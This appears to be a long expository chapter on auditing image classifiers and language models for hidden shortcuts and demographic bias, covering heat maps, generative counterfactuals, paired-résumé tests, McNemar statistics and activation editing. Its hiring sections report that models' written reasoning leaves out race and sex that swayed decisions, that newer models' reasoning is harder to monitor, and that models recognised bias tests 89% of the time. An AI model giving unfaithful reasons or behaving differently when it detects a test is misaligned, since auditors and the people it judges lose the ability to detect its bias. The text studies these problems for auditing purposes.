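A simple invented network shows why a heat map of an untagged image can fail to reveal that a network relies on the tag. The network's score for "before puberty" is the evidence from the bones, plus 6 if there is a tag. A hand with bone evidence of 1 scores 1 without a tag and 7 with one. Covering the corner where tags appear lowers the tagged image's score by 6 but leaves the untagged image's score unchanged. The heat map for the untagged image therefore attributes the whole score to the bones, as a normal network's map would.

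That heat map is faithful, because the tag played no part in this decision. The fault would show only in how the network classified a different image. An explanation can therefore satisfy the first premise of the case for explainable AI, faithfulness, but not the third, discovery.

An auditor might come across a tagged image by chance. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the auditor would then have to ask for an explanation of the class that goes with the tag, notice that the tag is the main feature, and know enough about medicine to judge it irrelevant.

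On hand X-rays, three of the four methods scored only 0.35 to 0.39 for an unknown tag, so the reliant and normal networks' maps for untagged images did differ, unlike in the invented example. This difference is little help in practice, because an auditor usually has no normal version of the network to compare against, and networks trained from different random starting points may produce different maps anyway.

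Concept activation has a similar limitation, because the auditor has to think of a possible bias, such as reliance on a hospital tag, before testing for it. TCAV, the method Adebayo and colleagues tested, needs a set of images that share a concept, such as "hospital tag". It finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, then measures how sensitive a class score is to movement in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than heat maps, but it detected blur less reliably. When they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between normal networks and those that relied on a spurious signal.

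Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments and grouping similar ones. When Adebayo and colleagues tried this, the segmentation picked out the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur. Proposing concepts is easier in text, where *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) found that the phrase "chest examination" pushed a classifier of X-ray reports towards "no finding".

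Training-point ranking estimates how much the error on a test image would change if the network had trained without a given image, and lists the most influential training images first. If a network relies on the tag, its list for a tagged hand contains many other tagged hands. An auditor might notice this, but only after choosing a tagged hand to test. A common quality check even made networks that relied on the tag look better. It measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class, and this share rose when the network relied on the tag, probably because the tagged images all belonged to one class.

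### Two hundred reviewers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. They told one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, not warned | Reliant model, warned |
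|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Prediction only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No unwarned group rejected the reliant model, and among the warned groups, only people who saw concept activation did. Heat maps helped slightly. Unwarned people who saw them rated the reliant model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. But a drop from 4 to 3 reflects only vague unease, and an auditor needs to identify the fault.

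About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model, and a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, particularly at recognising that a tag has no medical meaning, but they would still need to see an image with a tag in it.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the three similarity measures are hard to interpret. They built an ideal set of heat maps that always showed the shortcut where there was one to show, and a random set made of pure noise. A good measure should separate the two easily:

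| Heat maps | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

On the original three measures, noise scored almost as well as the ideal maps. An unknown-signal figure of 0.991 would also have meant rejecting the ideal maps. The way each team scaled its images may be part of the problem, because Adebayo and colleagues used the same index and report a similarity of almost zero for two images of random noise. If so, the exact figures from either study would be hard to rely on.

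The divergence score in the last column comes from a second classifier, which takes the place of the human auditor. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on a planted shortcut and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier to tell the two groups apart using explanations from 70 networks in each, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60. The score is its accuracy on that test, so 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, means that it found nothing useful in the explanations. Unlike the similarity measures, this score can be compared across heat maps, concepts and training-point rankings.

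Every method scored above 0.5. On one dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier used heat maps to identify networks that relied on the planted signal 99% to 100% of the time. It was still right at least 98% of the time when the maps came from images that lacked the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in those maps. Learning the shortcut had evidently changed how the networks processed other images too.

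Explanations of untagged images can contain evidence of a hidden shortcut. This weakens the broadest reading of Adebayo and colleagues' result but is of little help to an auditor. To train the classifier, Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 networks that they knew relied on the signal in question. Anyone who could build those networks would already know the signal and could test for it by adding it to some images. Cardozo and colleagues also used images of artificial shapes, and a shortcut may leave fainter traces in explanations of real X-rays.

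In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) asked which explanation methods work best on medical images. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays and added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive cases. The test images had the same artefact in the same proportion. The AUC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 when every positive case was marked, so an ordinary accuracy test would have favoured the most biased networks.

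They compared six methods by how much of the planted mark fell within the top 10% of highlighted pixels. SHAP located tags very well but vertical lines poorly, probably because it scores blocks of pixels and a small tag fits inside a block. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network used the mark, consistent with the false alarms in the earlier study. Attri-Net, an interpretable model that draws a map for each disease and then calculates its diagnosis from the maps with a logistic regression, performed best overall. Its performance gives some support to Rudin's case for building interpretable models, even for images.

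Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net are suitable for finding false reliance on a shortcut, but their test favored the methods. They scored the methods only on images where adding the mark reversed the prediction, and choosing those images requires knowing the mark. The study shows that the methods highlight the right pixels in these images, but because no people took part, it does not show that an auditor would find the images or understand them.

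### Race in an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard deep networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the networks did so with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. The AUC was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The AUC for Black patients measures how well a network distinguishes them from everyone else. Nobody has identified the cue that the networks use. Networks trained on chest X-rays from one hospital system also worked well on those from others.

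The researchers then tried to explain the result. They tested some possible cues by predicting race from the cue alone, and others by removing the cue from the images:

| Possible cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from them alone | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | Predict race from them alone | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from them alone | 0.64 to 0.65 |
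| Disease visible in the image | Use only patients with no finding | 0.95 for Black patients |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest pixels | 0.95 to 0.96 for Black patients |

None of these cues comes close to explaining the networks' performance. The result also held when the researchers used only images from one hospital location or one type of equipment.

Heat maps did not reveal the cue either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that five radiologists examined the maps. It describes the exercise as non-contributory because no region consistently informed the predictions. In the 2022 version, the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, and the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher. The highlighted regions evidently contained some of the information, but the rest of the image also contained a good deal.

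Further experiments show why a map of important regions was the wrong tool. Banerjee and colleagues divided each chest X-ray into nine squares and trained networks to tell white patients from others. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. When they kept only one square, it was 0.81 to 0.88 for any of the upper six and 0.60 to 0.75 for the lower three. If a network uses race information from all over the image, a masking method such as occlusion will give every region a low score, because the network can still get enough information from the rest.

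The cue is also not an obvious visible shape. The researchers filtered out the images' coarse structure until even the team's radiologists could not be sure they were X-rays, and the networks still predicted race well. Shrinking the images to 4 by 4 pixels made the predictions much worse, but they were still better than chance.

These results may not extend to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but they predicted race much less accurately, and those predictions did not generalize well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the networks inferred race by predicting known differences between the groups. Gichoya and colleagues tested such differences for X-rays and could not explain their result with them, although they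 allow that a combination of many features may be partly responsible.

### Inferring race and relying on it

A network that can infer race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues trained their main networks to predict race, unlike the networks a hospital would use. The earlier version of the paper includes a more worrying test, in which Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze everything except its final layer, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the same internal features. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

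This shows that the disease network's features contain information about race. It does not show that the diagnosis depends on it. Suppose a network has just two internal features, h₁ for fluid in the lungs and h₂ for some trace of race, and calculates

diagnosis score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

A new final layer can predict race from h₂ whatever the value of w₂. If w₂ is zero, race has no effect on the diagnosis. In a real network, the features are entangled. Banerjee and colleagues think networks probably use such cues in their decisions, but their experiment did not measure w₂.

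An auditor can run a counterfactual test on a job application by changing the applicant's name. The same test on an X-ray would have to change the patient's race and keep the disease the same, but nobody knows what to change in the image. The researchers could suppress the race information only by degrading the images so badly that a network would probably fail at diagnosis too.

Outcome figures are still available, and they are worrying. Gichoya and colleagues cite research by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues on networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays alone. Hospitals using these networks would wrongly declare Black and female patients healthy more often than white and male patients. These errors may delay treatment. A shortage of Black and female patients in the training data does not fully explain the gaps.

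Later work looked for a connection between the two findings. MIT describes a study of whether chest X-ray models use demographic attributes as shortcuts, and whether this makes their diagnoses less accurate for some groups. EMJ's *AI Model Bias in Diagnostic Medical Imaging* reports that the models best at predicting race also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups, with women and Black patients worst affected. This correlation across models would be expected if they relied on race, but it does not show that they did. A network might encode race strongly and make unequal errors for the same underlying reason, such as differences between the groups' diseases or images in its training data.

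Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misclassify all Black patients, radiologists could not tell from the images. That is true of a radiologist checking one X-ray at a time, but a hospital that recorded its patients' race and later diagnoses could detect the disparity by comparing error rates across racial groups. As with the Apple Card, this requires data on the protected attribute that the model never receives. Others could repeat the comparison, but it would not show what caused the disparity.

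### Pictures of a different decision

Another approach is to have software change the image and let doctors say what changed. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used it to audit five classifiers that look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin. Two of the five were smartphone apps. The audit has five steps:

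1. For each classifier, train a generative model that edits a photograph until the classifier changes its prediction. The edited image must look realistic and stay close to the original, and the training discourages changes that do not affect the prediction.
2. For each photograph, generate one version that the classifier calls benign and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard pairs in which the edit failed or left visible flaws.
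4. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, working separately, without telling them which version is which. They say which image looks more like melanoma and describe, in their own words, every difference they notice.
5. Count how often each difference appears across thousands of images, and in which direction it moves the prediction.

Comparing two edited versions of an image, rather than an edited version with the original, guards against mistaking a side effect of the editing software for something the classifier uses. The dermatologists could enter any difference they could describe, so this audit did not depend on a list of suspected biases drawn up in advance.

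The most common difference was the darkness of the mole or patch, which dermatologists also use. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint in the photograph. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of the tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs. Pinker images made one classifier, DeepDerm, more likely to predict benign and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict malignant, as the edited pairs had suggested. A heat map would probably have missed this, because a tint covers the whole image.

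The finding most relevant to fairness was that, in ordinary photographs, darker skin around the mole consistently went with a prediction of cancer. This difference was the second most frequent in those photographs and was most prominent in a classifier whose training images showed only light skin. An earlier study that tested skin tone directly had found that such classifiers do worse on darker skin. DeGrave and colleagues found a possible reason without looking for skin tone, which is much better evidence that explanations can uncover unsuspected bias than the odd word "nitrous" in a hate speech classifier.

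The bias is not fully established, because the generative models may have mixed up skin tone with lighting and camera exposure, and the edited images cannot separate them. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less well. An auditor would still have to compare error rates between patients with light and dark skin to find out how much harm results.

Stanford HAI, an institute at one of the universities involved, says that the method can readily be applied to radiology. Similar methods have produced results on chest X-rays. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes StylEx, which generates images that exaggerate one learned attribute at a time for a panel of experts to interpret. StylEx revealed that underexposed X-rays were associated with predictions of abnormality. *Reconstruction of patient-specific confounders in AI-based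 radiologic image interpretation using generative pretraining* (2024) used generated X-rays to show where signs of a patient's treatment might mislead a network. Readers agreed closely on what they saw, with a kappa of 0.8 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (Kumar, Kriz and colleagues, 2025) used models that edit chest X-rays in response to text to look for properties of the data that may be unknown.

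Much of this still rests on expert judgement. In the skin audit, dermatologists decided which edited images were too flawed to use, described the differences and judged which were medically meaningful. Some of those judgements are debatable. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they may reflect sun exposure, which is a risk factor. The counts are also only a rough guide to what matters most, because the dermatologists may miss a subtle change that strongly affects a prediction. Other experts using another generative model could produce a different list, so an auditor should test each item directly, as DeGrave and colleagues did for the pink tint.

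DeGrave and colleagues also needed copies of the classifiers to audit them. The developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to provide copies, so the team could not examine those.

StylEx may be weakest for cues that people cannot perceive. Google Research has applied it to a network that predicts race from chest X-rays. If the network depends on a faint texture across the whole image, StylEx may reproduce a change in that texture perfectly, but the two X-rays may still look identical to radiologists.

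## Language models that screen job applicants

A language model that screens job applications can write out its reasoning in a chain of thought, whereas an X-ray classifier gives doctors only a score. Many auditors would read that reasoning first. If race or sex counted for or against an applicant in it, that would be direct evidence of bias. If neither was mentioned, an auditor with access to the model's internals could look for race and sex in its activations.

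*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims over its AI screening tools. The plaintiffs allege that the tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

Researchers test language models for hiring bias much as economists test employers, by submitting the same résumé under different names. In earlier tests with short prompts, telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this still works when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed the names to signal race and sex, and included one of four anti-bias instructions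 in every prompt. To some prompts they added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

With simple prompts, four open models interviewed Black and white candidates at rates within about 2 percentage points of each other. Adding details about Meta to the prompt raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when these commercial models had to reason first, but it returned with the top-10% instruction. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet there. Averaged over the four instructions against bias, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and they reached 15 points with a single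 instruction.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, so they deleted it and reran the test with the commercial models. The gaps stayed about the same size.

A model that passes a bias audit with one prompt can fail with another, so an audit of a hiring system has to use the employer's own prompt.

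Taking names off résumés does not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks removed them and added a line saying the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one in the same two cities (Georgetown or Emory). The open models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. *Beyond the Name* (2026) measured how well ethnicity can be recovered from de-identified résumés for professional jobs in Australia, and warns that recovering it does not prove an effect on hiring. The same caution applied to networks that could infer race from X-rays.

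### Reasons that never mention race

Karvonen and Marks then checked whether the models' written justifications mentioned race or gender. For the settings in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a statistically significant gap, they searched the justifications for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also tested Claude Sonnet 4, whose reasoning is trained by reinforcement learning, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge race or sex for any of them.

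An example from a lending test shows why reading a model's reasons one at a time fails to reveal bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the applicant was Caucasian, the model described the income as exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud, and rejected the loan. When he was African American, it described the same income as strong and approved the loan. Either explanation could pass as a loan officer's honest judgement, so the bias is visible only when the two are compared.

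Karvonen and Marks suggest that a chain of thought is more faithful on tasks that a model cannot do without it. A model can screen a résumé without one, so it can write a plausible justification that leaves out what influenced the decision. Asking for the reasoning still removed the gap in one setting, so the reasoning seems to affect the decision even though it does not fully explain it.

Some models do mention demographics. Arcuschin and colleagues found that one concept related to race was mentioned in 6% of GPT-4.1's ordinary responses and 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's. In university admissions, Grok's reasoning sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage, which an auditor could quote as evidence. In loan decisions, its reasoning mentioned the applicant's background but described it as irrelevant. An auditor should not rely on that description, because the background may still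 have influenced the decision.

So an auditor may find evidence of bias in a model's chain of thought, but finding none doesn't show that the model is unbiased. Newer models may be even harder to audit this way. Lindsey points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that someone who reads it is less likely to catch a problem.

### Searching for factors the reasoning leaves out

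If reasons are unreliable, an auditor can go back to counterfactual tests, but those need a list of things to change. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that writes the list itself. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

1. **Propose concepts.** The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones, takes three from each and asks a language model, OpenAI's o3, which features might sway a biased reader. o3 sees the applications but not the tested model's decisions.
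2. **Create pairs.** Another model rewrites each application in two versions, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite. A further model checks whether the versions differ in other ways. This check removed 42% of the proposed concepts.
3. **Compare decisions.** The tested model decides on both versions, and a statistical test, McNemar's test, checks whether the decisions that flip mostly favour one version.
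4. **Correct for the number of concepts.** The more concepts the program tests, the stronger the evidence it demands for each.
5. **Check the reasoning.** A model reads the reasoning in the pairs where the decision flipped. If more than 30% of it cites the concept as a factor, the program drops the concept, because it is looking for influences that the reasoning leaves out.

To save queries, the program also runs the last check at the start, on the original applications, and drops any concept routinely cited in the reasoning.

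McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose an auditor has 2,500 loan applications and makes a second version of each by adding one sentence that says the applicant belongs to a minority religion. The numbers are invented:

| | Approved without the sentence | Refused without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with the sentence | 1,200 | 224 |
| Refused with the sentence | 131 | 945 |

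The 2,145 pairs with matching decisions say nothing about which version the model prefers. Of the other 355, 224 flipped in favour of the sentence and 131 against it. The gap in approval rates is

(224 − 131) / 2,500 = 0.037

or 3.7 points. If the sentence made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the counts are from an even split:

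z = (224 − 131) / √(224 + 131) = 93 / 18.8 ≈ 4.9

A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a million tries.

The pairing gives the test much more statistical power. If the auditor had compared 2,500 applications with the sentence to 2,500 unrelated ones without it, the same approval rates would have given a z of only about 2.6.

That difference matters when the program tests many concepts. With 100 harmless concepts and the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of concepts, so with 100 concepts, each needs a p-value below 0.05%, or a z-score of about 3.5. The religious sentence passes this stricter test only with paired data. Arcuschin and colleagues typically tested between 30 and 190 concepts per model.

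The program can also stop early. It starts with 200 pairs and adds more in stages. With 100 concepts and 2,500 pairs in total, a result would need a z-score of about 12 to be significant after the first 200 pairs, and this threshold falls to 3.5 by the end. The program drops concepts that have almost no chance of reaching significance. Together, these rules reduced the number of queries by about a third.

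The coin-toss comparison assumes that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues used the same test with four pairs for each job posting, and pairs that share a posting are likely to get similar treatment. They therefore also resampled whole postings to see how much the gap varied, and reached the same conclusions. An auditor who reuses a résumé or a posting should also resample in this way.

### What the search found

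Arcuschin and colleagues ran the program on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models made decisions on 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table counts the models in which each factor had a significant influence that the reasoning mostly left out:

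| Applicants favoured | Hiring | Loans | Admissions | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 5 | 3 | 6.0 |
| Black or other minority applicants | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Members of a minority religion | – | 1 | – | 3.7 |
| Spanish speakers | 1 | – | – | 4.0 |
| Writers of correct English | – | 3 | – | 4.8 |
| Writers with a formal tone | – | 2 | – | 4.4 |

Every gender gap favoured women and every racial gap favoured the minority group, as in Karvonen and Marks's tests. The hiring gaps were roughly 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points in those tests, probably because every model in this study reasoned before deciding.

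The last three rows are more interesting for an audit because few people would have thought to test them. In one pair, an applicant with a good credit score asked Gemma 3 27B for a loan to pay for a holiday. In the casual version, the applicant claimed to have been "pretty good about handling my money". The model rejected the application, and its reasoning treated the holiday as a red flag. In the formal version, the applicant described diligently managing finances, and the model approved the loan and found the holiday acceptable. A bank that used this model would reward a writing style that may well depend on education or first language.

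Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by something in the input. They do not call these influences unfair, and they leave the user to judge whether a shift is wrong. Correct English may be a fair requirement for a job that consists of writing reports. It is much harder to defend as a condition for a loan when the applicant's income and credit record are on the form. An auditor has to argue separately whether the influence is fair, as with credit history in lending.

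Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B, instructing it to favour certain applicants either secretly or openly. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. But the researchers chose the planted concepts from those the program had already proposed. The test therefore shows that the later steps work, but doesn't measure how often o3 fails to propose the right concept.

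Repeated runs gave similar but not identical findings. In five runs on loans with Gemma 3 12B, the program found a gender bias every time, a bias towards formal writing four times and a bias towards minority applicants twice. No two runs found opposite biases. A single run that finds no bias from a factor is weak evidence that the factor is harmless, and anyone who wants to repeat a finding needs the list of concepts and the actual pairs.

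The size of a reported gap is also uncertain. Arcuschin and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because strict thresholds suppress borderline results. That is a good reason to think the program missed some biases, but strict thresholds also favour results that chance has enlarged, so the gaps that passed may be somewhat too big. When the researchers regenerated the pairs for nine hiring concepts with Gemma 3 12B, willingness to relocate, which the program had not reported as a bias, shifted decisions by 2.2 to 3.1 points, compared with 2.0 to 2.3 points for race.

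An auditor checking for fairness should run the same tests but report every significant influence, noting whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. The program drops a bias from its results if the reasoning mentions it, but a model that prefers one race is no fairer for saying so. The program also counts a sentence such as "religion is not a factor" as mentioning religion. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entry in the admissions column largely for this reason, and Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases still exist.

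The case for explainable AI depends heavily on its ability to discover unexpected factors, but this search found some without any explanation of the model. The candidate factors came from reading applications, and paired decisions showed which ones mattered. The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers instead drew their list from alterations that had changed a classifier's predictions. A search that starts from guesses will miss any factor the guesser doesn't think of. For example, o3 would be very unlikely to propose the word "nitrous" for a hate speech classifier.

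A screening model may develop new biases after an auditor has chosen which ones to test for. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game that researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago gave to language models. The candidates belonged to four invented ethnic groups and were all equally likely to succeed at any job. After each hire, the player learned whether the candidate had succeeded. Human players had generalised from a few bad results to a whole group, and the models were even more likely to develop such biases. An employer that feeds hiring results back into its screening model would have to repeat the audit while the system is in use.

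### Newer models and tests they recognise

All the models in these two studies now have successors, and later tests give a calmer picture. Gao and colleagues put 24,024 pairs of invented candidates to each of 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The two candidates in a pair differed only in name, and each model answered yes or no to a phone interview. A positive gap favours white-sounding names:

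| Model | Released | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names by more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers. Every model from 2024 or later had either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names. The gap for GPT-5.4-mini could easily be due to chance. Gao and colleagues interpret these results as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of a single model.

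In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five more recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked candidates for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. In the yes-or-no hiring test, the racial gap was 0.2 points, with an interval of less than a point, so a gap of 6 points would have been obvious.

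This is good evidence about short prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal and switched off reasoning where they could, and short prompts are also where Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias in older models. The result does not show how the newer models would respond to a careers page and an instruction to select the top 10%. It also rests on only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

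They also ran a counterfactual test in which four candidates in a ranking had identical profiles but different names. The models always ranked them equally, and did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards, in an open question, what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Showing a model identical candidates side by side therefore reveals little about how it treats real applicants, who are never identical.

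Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the comparison by giving the four candidates profiles of different quality and balancing which names went with which profiles across many requests. Only 2% of open-ended answers then described a bias test. In a multiple-choice version, 70% of answers identified a bias test, but so did 74% for rankings with no racial contrast, so the listed options had apparently suggested the answer.

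Vohra and Ravikiran found that details of the set-up had effects as large as any racial difference they measured. The first candidate on a list gained about 0.11 places. In another part of the study, new wording seemed to shift a result against Black candidates by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but this was because the names had been assigned to different applications. The effect shrank to 0.01 when they compared matching applications. Auditors need to balance the order of candidates and check that each group's names appear on the same profiles.

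### Moving activations to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the open models, using internal directions. If a model's average activations for text about white people and for text about Black people differ, the line between the two averages is a direction for race.

To find it, they ran the model on invented decision scenarios, separate from the résumés, in which names or explicit descriptions signalled race or sex. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average activations for the two groups at one layer. They calculated

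d = (r₁ − r₂) / (σ + ε)

where σ is the standard deviation of each activation and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by σ stops a few activations with very large values from dominating. They scaled d to length 1 and called the result u. The projection v · u says how far along this direction an activation v lies. The neutral value is halfway between the two groups:

b = ½ (r₁ · u + r₂ · u)

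While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves every activation to that halfway point and leaves everything at right angles to the direction alone:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Take an invented example with only two activations, where u = (0.6, 0.8) and the groups' averages lie at 4 and 2, so b = 3. A résumé produces v = (5, 2.5), whose projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. The edit subtracts 2u and gives v′ = (3.8, 0.9), whose projection is 3. Whatever the name on the résumé, the model now finds the same value along the race direction. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex together, at every layer and every token. (If the two directions overlap, the correction for one slightly disturbs the other.)

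With the edit, the gaps were typically under 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the tests with careers pages and the top-10% instruction. General ability fell only slightly for most models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In settings that had shown no bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is stronger evidence about causes than the X-ray researchers had. They could read race from a disease network's internal features but could not tell whether the diagnosis depended on it. Karvonen and Marks edited the race direction and the gap nearly vanished, so most of the gap must have depended on whatever lies along that direction. The college results are the clearest evidence, because the edit came from scenarios unrelated to those colleges and still sharply reduced the preference for Howard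 and Morehouse. If the models had been responding to prestige or location, editing a race direction should have made little difference.

The direction may still encode more than race. First names also suggest social class, and an average over names captures whatever else differs between the groups. An auditor repeating the experiment would also want to edit some random directions, to check whether the gap shrinks no matter which direction is edited.

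The edit also works only on what a straight line can capture. A model could represent race in a curved or conditional way that the edit misses, which might partly explain the remaining gap of up to 2.5 points. The edit covers only Black and white candidates and only men and women. Age, disability and a preference for formal writing would each need their own direction, so someone would first have to suspect that they affect the model's decisions.

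Karvonen and Marks had no access to the activations of GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, so they knew those models showed a gap but could not use activations to test its cause.

### Finding gender features without a list

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe a related method called SHIFT, which first identifies what a model uses and then has a person decide which parts are suspicious. They trained a classifier on top of a language model to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could succeed by learning sex instead of profession.

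SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features, then estimates how strongly each feature affects the classifier's answers. A person picks out the influential features that are irrelevant to the task, and the researchers set those to zero. They can also retrain the classifier afterwards. According to the *Sparse Feature Circuits* project page, the repaired classifier predicted profession as well as one trained on balanced data, in which sex did not predict profession.

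This is the kind of discovery that advocates of explainable AI hope for, because in principle a reviewer can find a bias without suspecting it beforehand, by recognising an irrelevant feature. But the researchers in this experiment had planted the bias and knew what to expect. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* also argues that the task is too easy, because features that respond to single words, such as "she", would be enough to pass it. A hiring model that infers race from an alumni network is harder to audit, because the relevant feature may not correspond to any particular word.

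*SAEBench* (2025) later turned the test into an automatic benchmark that scores a sparse autoencoder by the share of the possible improvement in accuracy it achieves. For example, if removing features raises accuracy at predicting profession from 60% to 84%, and a perfect repair would raise it to 90%, the score is 24/30, or 0.8. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares SHIFT with a new way of finding the features, but people still pick out the gender features by hand.

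In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features behind racial and gender stereotypes about professions from Gemma-2-9B, and the model could still recognise the demographics that names suggest. Recognising a group and relying on it in a decision are thus at least partly separate inside the model. Choosing which features to remove by their estimated effect on the output worked better for race and gender, while choosing them by their correlation with the attribute worked better for stereotypes about education. An auditor who used only one of these methods could therefore miss features that the other would find.

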